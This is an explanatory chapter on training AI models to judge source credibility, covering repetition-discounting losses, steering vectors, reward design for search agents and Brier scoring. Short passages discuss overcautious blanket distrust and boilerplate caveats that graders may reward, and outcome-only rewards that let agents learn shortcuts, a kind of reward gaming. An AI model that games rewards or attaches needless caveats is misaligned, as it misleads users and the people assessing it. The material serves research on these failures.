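The effect of a media literacy tip depends partly on what it recommends. In *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust in traditional media*, Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024) gave Americans tips that encouraged trust in reliable news, suspicion of false news, or both. All three kinds helped people tell true news from false. The trusting tips raised acceptance of true news, the suspicious ones lowered acceptance of false news, and the mixed ones did both. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues report in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that practice with feedback also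 helps. People who are told after each item whether they were right can discover that they have been too harsh, which they can't learn from a warning.

In Hoes and colleagues' American sample, all the effects had disappeared a week later. A model's training doesn't wear off, so a model that learns to distrust everything will keep doing so until somebody retrains it.

### Telling a model to be careful

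The simplest method is an instruction in the prompt, much like a media literacy tip. Schuster and colleagues found that telling models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped but was usually not enough. The instruction reduced the influence of one user who posted a table twice more than that of two users who agreed with each other, which is desirable because agreement between users is better evidence than repetition by one.

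Instructions can also have too little effect, like Shah and Ozgur's reminder to cross-reference, or too much, like the note about reprints that made Gemini overcorrect. But a developer can change a prompt in a minute. The developer can also test the model on the same sham and genuine organizations with and without a sentence of advice, to see whether it improves judgment or only adds suspicion.

### Training a model to discount repetition

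Schuster and colleagues got much further by changing the model's weights. They started with two copies of Gemma 3 4B. One, the teacher, stayed as it was. The other, the student, received a small set of additional weights that training could adjust. Each training example was a pair of prompts about the same conflict between a newspaper and a person. In one prompt each source's table appeared once, and in the other one of the tables appeared twice. Training reduced this quantity:

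*loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ student with repetition)*

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The term weighted 0.2 keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. Without it, training on repeated tables could disturb the model's behavior on prompts without repetition. The term weighted 0.8 trains the student to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the teacher would have answered it without the repetition.

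Suppose the teacher and the student both give the newspaper's date a probability of 70 percent when each table appears once, so the part of the loss weighted 0.2 is zero. When the person's table appears twice, the student gives the newspaper's date only 40 percent. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18, and multiplying by 0.8 gives a loss of about 0.15. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss, which moves its probability back toward 70 percent.

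The researchers trained the student on 1,500 conflicts about 12 fictional entities, then for another 200 steps on only the no-repetition part. They tested it on the other 361 entities with government agencies and social media users, neither of which had appeared in training. The figures are averages over seven training runs.

| Comparison, in percentage points | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
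| Government or no source: effect of repetition | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Government or no source: preference for government | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government or social media: effect of repetition | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| Government or social media: preference for government | 3.4 | 9.1 |

In the comparison with no source, training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2 percent and kept 72.5 percent of the original preference. The trained model also had a prompt to consider credibility, so these results don't isolate the effect of the new weights.

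This is the most promising result for a model facing five copies of one press release, because what the student learned carried over to kinds of sources it hadn't trained on. But the student is trained to match the teacher's preferences, good or bad, so if the teacher trusts every "Institute", a student that copies it perfectly will too. The preference for government sources over social media also nearly tripled, which was not intended.

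A model should also become at least a little more confident when a second table from an independent source agrees with the first. Training only on pairs in which the second source repeats the first could teach the model to ignore agreement altogether, so a developer would want to include some pairs with independent sources and reward greater confidence there.

Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that in their setting, software could simply delete the duplicate tables. Real copies differ in their wording, so a trained model would be useful, but the team doesn't know whether the method works in more realistic settings.

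### Subtracting deference

Mammen and colleagues left the weights alone and changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They collected about 90 questions and had a correct answer to each written in four styles, from expert to beginner. An expert-style answer on criminal law used phrases such as "requisite mental state", and the beginner's version explained that the person "meant to do the crime". None of the answers mentioned a title. The researchers ran the expert and beginner versions through the model, averaged the activations for each, and took the difference:

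*v = average activation for expert answers − average activation for beginner answers*

This *steering vector* is a direction inside the model that corresponds roughly to sounding like an expert. Subtracting it while the model answered exam questions made the model less likely to follow a physician who endorsed a wrong answer. On MedMCQA, a medical exam dataset, accuracy moved back toward its level without an endorsement. Subtraction worked best in the middle third of the model's layers. Adding the vector instead made endorsements from low-status people more persuasive.

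A vector built from writing style reduces the effect of a job title, which suggests that the model represents the two similarly. The model may therefore defer to a forty-page report in confident technical prose just as it defers to a physician's title.

Mammen and colleagues, however, report the recovery only for misleading endorsements. A developer also needs to know how the subtraction affects correct endorsements, because it could make the model ignore physicians who are right. By the figures given earlier for the DeepSeek model, following physicians who were right on 90 percent of the questions would raise its accuracy by about 31 points. A vector that removed all their influence would eliminate that gain. A fixed subtraction also can't distinguish a real physician from someone who typed the title, which is the judgment the model needs to make.

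### Labels and two-sided practice

Another approach is to give the model a credibility rating for each source and train it to use those ratings when it generates an answer. Pan and colleagues (2024) trained models this way, using a method called credibility-aware generation. It is useful where somebody has already rated the sources, as a hospital might for its own library. If nobody has rated an institute, a person or another system still has to judge its credibility. A wrong rating could do more harm than none, because the model has learned to follow it.

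In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) generated dialogues in which one model tried to persuade another to change its answer, sometimes from right to wrong and sometimes from wrong to right. They trained models to prefer holding firm in the first case and giving way in the second. Training only for resistance made models resist good corrections too, while training in both directions gave the best results on a mixture of the two cases. Training in both directions also made the outcome of a discussion between two models depend less on which one spoke first.

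The design of those dialogues carries over directly, although they didn't require the model to look anybody up. For every sham organization that a model learns to reject, it should learn to accept a genuine but obscure one, and only the evidence should distinguish the two.

### Rewards for models that search

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try a task many times and strengthening the behavior that earns a reward. Developers increasingly use it to train search agents, which run a series of searches before answering. According to *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), Search-R1, R1-Searcher and ReSearch mainly reward a correct final answer, while DeepRetrieval rewards the quality of the pages found. Neither reward directly assesses whether sources are independent or how the agent handled a conflict between them.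 The paper proposes reward models trained to score both.

Rewarding only the final answer can teach a model to be gullible. Suppose the top search result is right for 95 percent of the training questions. An agent that copies it gets 95 percent of the possible reward after one search, so careful checking can add only a little. The agent learns to trust the top result, which works until somebody plants a misleading page there. Song and colleagues saw something similar when small models learned to favor a shop that usually had the better product and kept favoring it even when it didn't.

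Three other papers from 2026 propose rewarding more than the final answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that rewarding outcomes alone lets agents earn reward through shortcuts and hallucinations. It adds a reward for thorough reasoning, factual grounding and connected evidence, but only when the final answer is right. Training usually gives every step of a successful run the same credit. *STAMP* (2026) gives extra credit to the search or page that first exposed the verified evidence, without needing people to label each step. When an agent is checking an institute, that step might be the search that found a listed professor's real staff page.

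*SOAR* (2026) combines rewards for giving the exact right answer, following the required format and being consistent about sources. The consistency reward depends on whether the source the agent declares matches the evidence it used. That should discourage an agent from naming a regulator when it relied on a press release. But the reward doesn't measure whether the source was reliable, so an agent could earn it by accurately declaring that it relied on the International Institute for Indoor Air Standards.

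Rewards like these could help train a model to evaluate sources, but none of them directly rewards telling a sham institute from a genuine one. A developer would have to add a reward for that.

### A proposed recipe

The recipe below is a proposal. It borrows from the studies above, but nobody has tested the combination.

The developer would train the model on files of documents about organizations, built like those in the crossed test described earlier, so that the name predicts nothing and shams make true claims as often as genuine bodies do. The developer could also adapt Schuster and colleagues' loss to penalize the model whenever changing only the name changes its estimate.

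Training should teach the model to discount only the words that anybody can use as evidence of authority. A .gov address is hard to fake, so only real agencies should have one in the training files. Otherwise the model will learn to ignore good evidence along with the bad.

For each file, the model would search if it wanted to and then give the probability that the body is a sham. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the truth, which is 1 for a sham and 0 for a genuine body. Lower is better. If the evidence justifies a probability of *q* and the model answers *p*, its expected score is:

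*q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)*

The model can't change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the model scores best by giving the probability that the evidence supports. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. The unsquared difference is not proper. If the evidence justified 23 percent, a model scored that way would do best by answering zero, and it would learn to round every probability to zero or 100 percent.

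The table shows the average Brier scores of five strategies when one organization in ten is a sham. The scores for the last three are based on the invented figures from the earlier examples of a search that finds nothing and a check of the staff list.

| Strategy | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always answer 90 percent | 0.73 |
| Always answer 10 percent | 0.09 |
| Search, but assume that half of all bodies are shams | 0.19 |
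| Search, knowing that one in ten is a sham | 0.081 |
| Also check the staff list when the search finds nothing | 0.057 |

Blanket distrust scores very badly. A model that always gives a 90 percent probability that a body is a sham gets a penalty of 0.01 on each sham and 0.81 on each genuine body, for an average of 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. Always answering 10 percent averages 0.09 without distinguishing any sham from any genuine body, so a developer shouldn't read a low score as good judgment unless it is below 0.09, which a model can achieve only by using evidence.

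The last two rows also suggest how to reward useful checks. It is safer to score the model on its final Brier score, with a small penalty for each check, than to reward it for changing its mind, because it could then start with a deliberately bad estimate and correct it. Checking the staff list improves the expected score by 0.070 when a search has found no coverage, but by only 0.009 when the search has found independent coverage, because the chance of a sham is then already down to 3 percent. With a penalty of 0.02, the model would learn to check the staff lists of obscure institutes and skip those of well-documented ones. Extra credit for the step that exposed the evidence, as in *STAMP*, could help it learn which searches to run.

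For each file, the model should also give a separate probability that the attributed claim is true, and graders should check its answer to the user against both probabilities. Otherwise, the model might learn to identify a sham but still repeat the sham's conclusion to the user.

### An even split teaches the wrong base rate

At a realistic base rate of 10%, a developer who collects 1,000 files would get only 100 shams, too few to teach a model much. Using 500 of each would provide more shams, but a model that learned perfectly from that set would learn that half of all unfamiliar institutes are fake.

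The model in the middle row of the table weighs its search results correctly but uses the wrong base rate. After a fruitless search it answers 73 percent instead of 23, and even after finding independent coverage it answers 22 percent instead of 3. Its score of 0.19 is about twice as bad as that of a model that ignores the evidence and always answers 10 percent.

The developer can keep the even split and correct for it during training by giving each sham a weight of 0.2 and each genuine body a weight of 1.8. Shams then make up a tenth of the total weight, matching the real base rate. Alternatively, the developer can correct the model's answers afterwards by dividing its odds that a body is a sham by nine, because those odds were 1 to 1 in training but are really 1 to 9. An answer of 73 percent, or odds of about 2.7 to 1, becomes 0.30 to 1, or 23 percent.

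Both corrections assume that the developer knows the real base rate and that a single rate fits every case. Training the model on several base rates, with the relevant information in each prompt, may work better. For example, one prompt could state that a file came from a hospital's list of charities, and another that it was the first search result for a question no other page answers. The model would then learn to adjust its starting estimate to the circumstances, which a single correction can't teach it.

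### How this training could go wrong

A model that adds "I couldn't independently verify this organization" to every answer will pass any test of gullibility, and graders may even reward the sentence because it sounds careful. But if it appears in 95 percent of answers about shams and 95 percent of answers about genuine organizations, its likelihood ratio is 1, and it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. Training should treat a caveat as a judgment about the organization and penalize it when the evidence doesn't support it. For example, a model should be penalized for giving the World Health Organization the same warning as a week-old website.

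A model can also score well easily by memorizing a list of approved bodies. If the reward goes up whenever an answer cites a highly rated source, the model can stop judging sources and cite the same few hundred sites. That would protect users from most shams, but it would also exclude nearly every small charity, and the list would go out of date. This strategy stops working if training includes files about bodies that appear on no list and the developer regularly adds new ones.

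Raters' politics affect how they judge answers for training. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) separates three influences on whether people accept a piece of information: how well they tell true from false, how readily they accept information in general (their response criterion), and whether it fits their own views. Raters who demand more evidence from think tanks on the other side will teach the model to do the same. Hiring equal numbers from each side may not solve this, since a model could learn to guess a user's politics and apply the standard that user would like. It is safer to ask raters the kind of narrow, factual questions that suit a test. The developer should then measure the model's response criterion separately for left-leaning and right-leaning bodies with equally good evidence.

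A model can also accidentally learn to distrust anything new. If a developer invents the sham organizations this year and takes the genuine ones from public registers, most of the genuine ones will be older, so a recent founding date will predict a sham. Crossing the names does not fix this. Age needs crossing too, with some shams that claim a long history and some genuine councils that opened last month. Website quality also needs crossing, since a charity run by volunteers will often have a worse site than a propaganda firm can pay for.

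### What the developers' written rules ask for

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its model Claude should behave, says Claude should use judgment about search results, documents and tool outputs. It says Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be skeptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. It also comes close to a rule against authority bias by asking Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when that conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body.

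The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec instruct models to describe the significant views on a disputed question, especially those that reliable sources support, and to express uncertainty where it matters. The Model Spec puts more weight on reliable sources in general, while Anthropic's document is more explicit that an official source can be wrong. The two would lead to the same answer in most cases, but they might have differed in March 2020, when a model following Anthropic's wording would have had clearer permission to question the World Health Organization's position on the airborne spread of COVID-19.

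Both documents also tell models to treat instructions inside a web page as information, not commands. This protects models against pages written to control them, but it doesn't determine whether they should believe a page's claims. A model can follow none of the instructions on the institute's website and still believe its report on gas stoves.

Neither document explains how to recognize an unreliable source when the name is unfamiliar, and that guidance probably doesn't belong in a general statement of principles. In practice, the model will learn what "low-quality" means from its training examples. If the unreliable websites in those examples all look amateurish, it will learn to distrust the patients' charity with the homemade site and trust the International Burke Institute.
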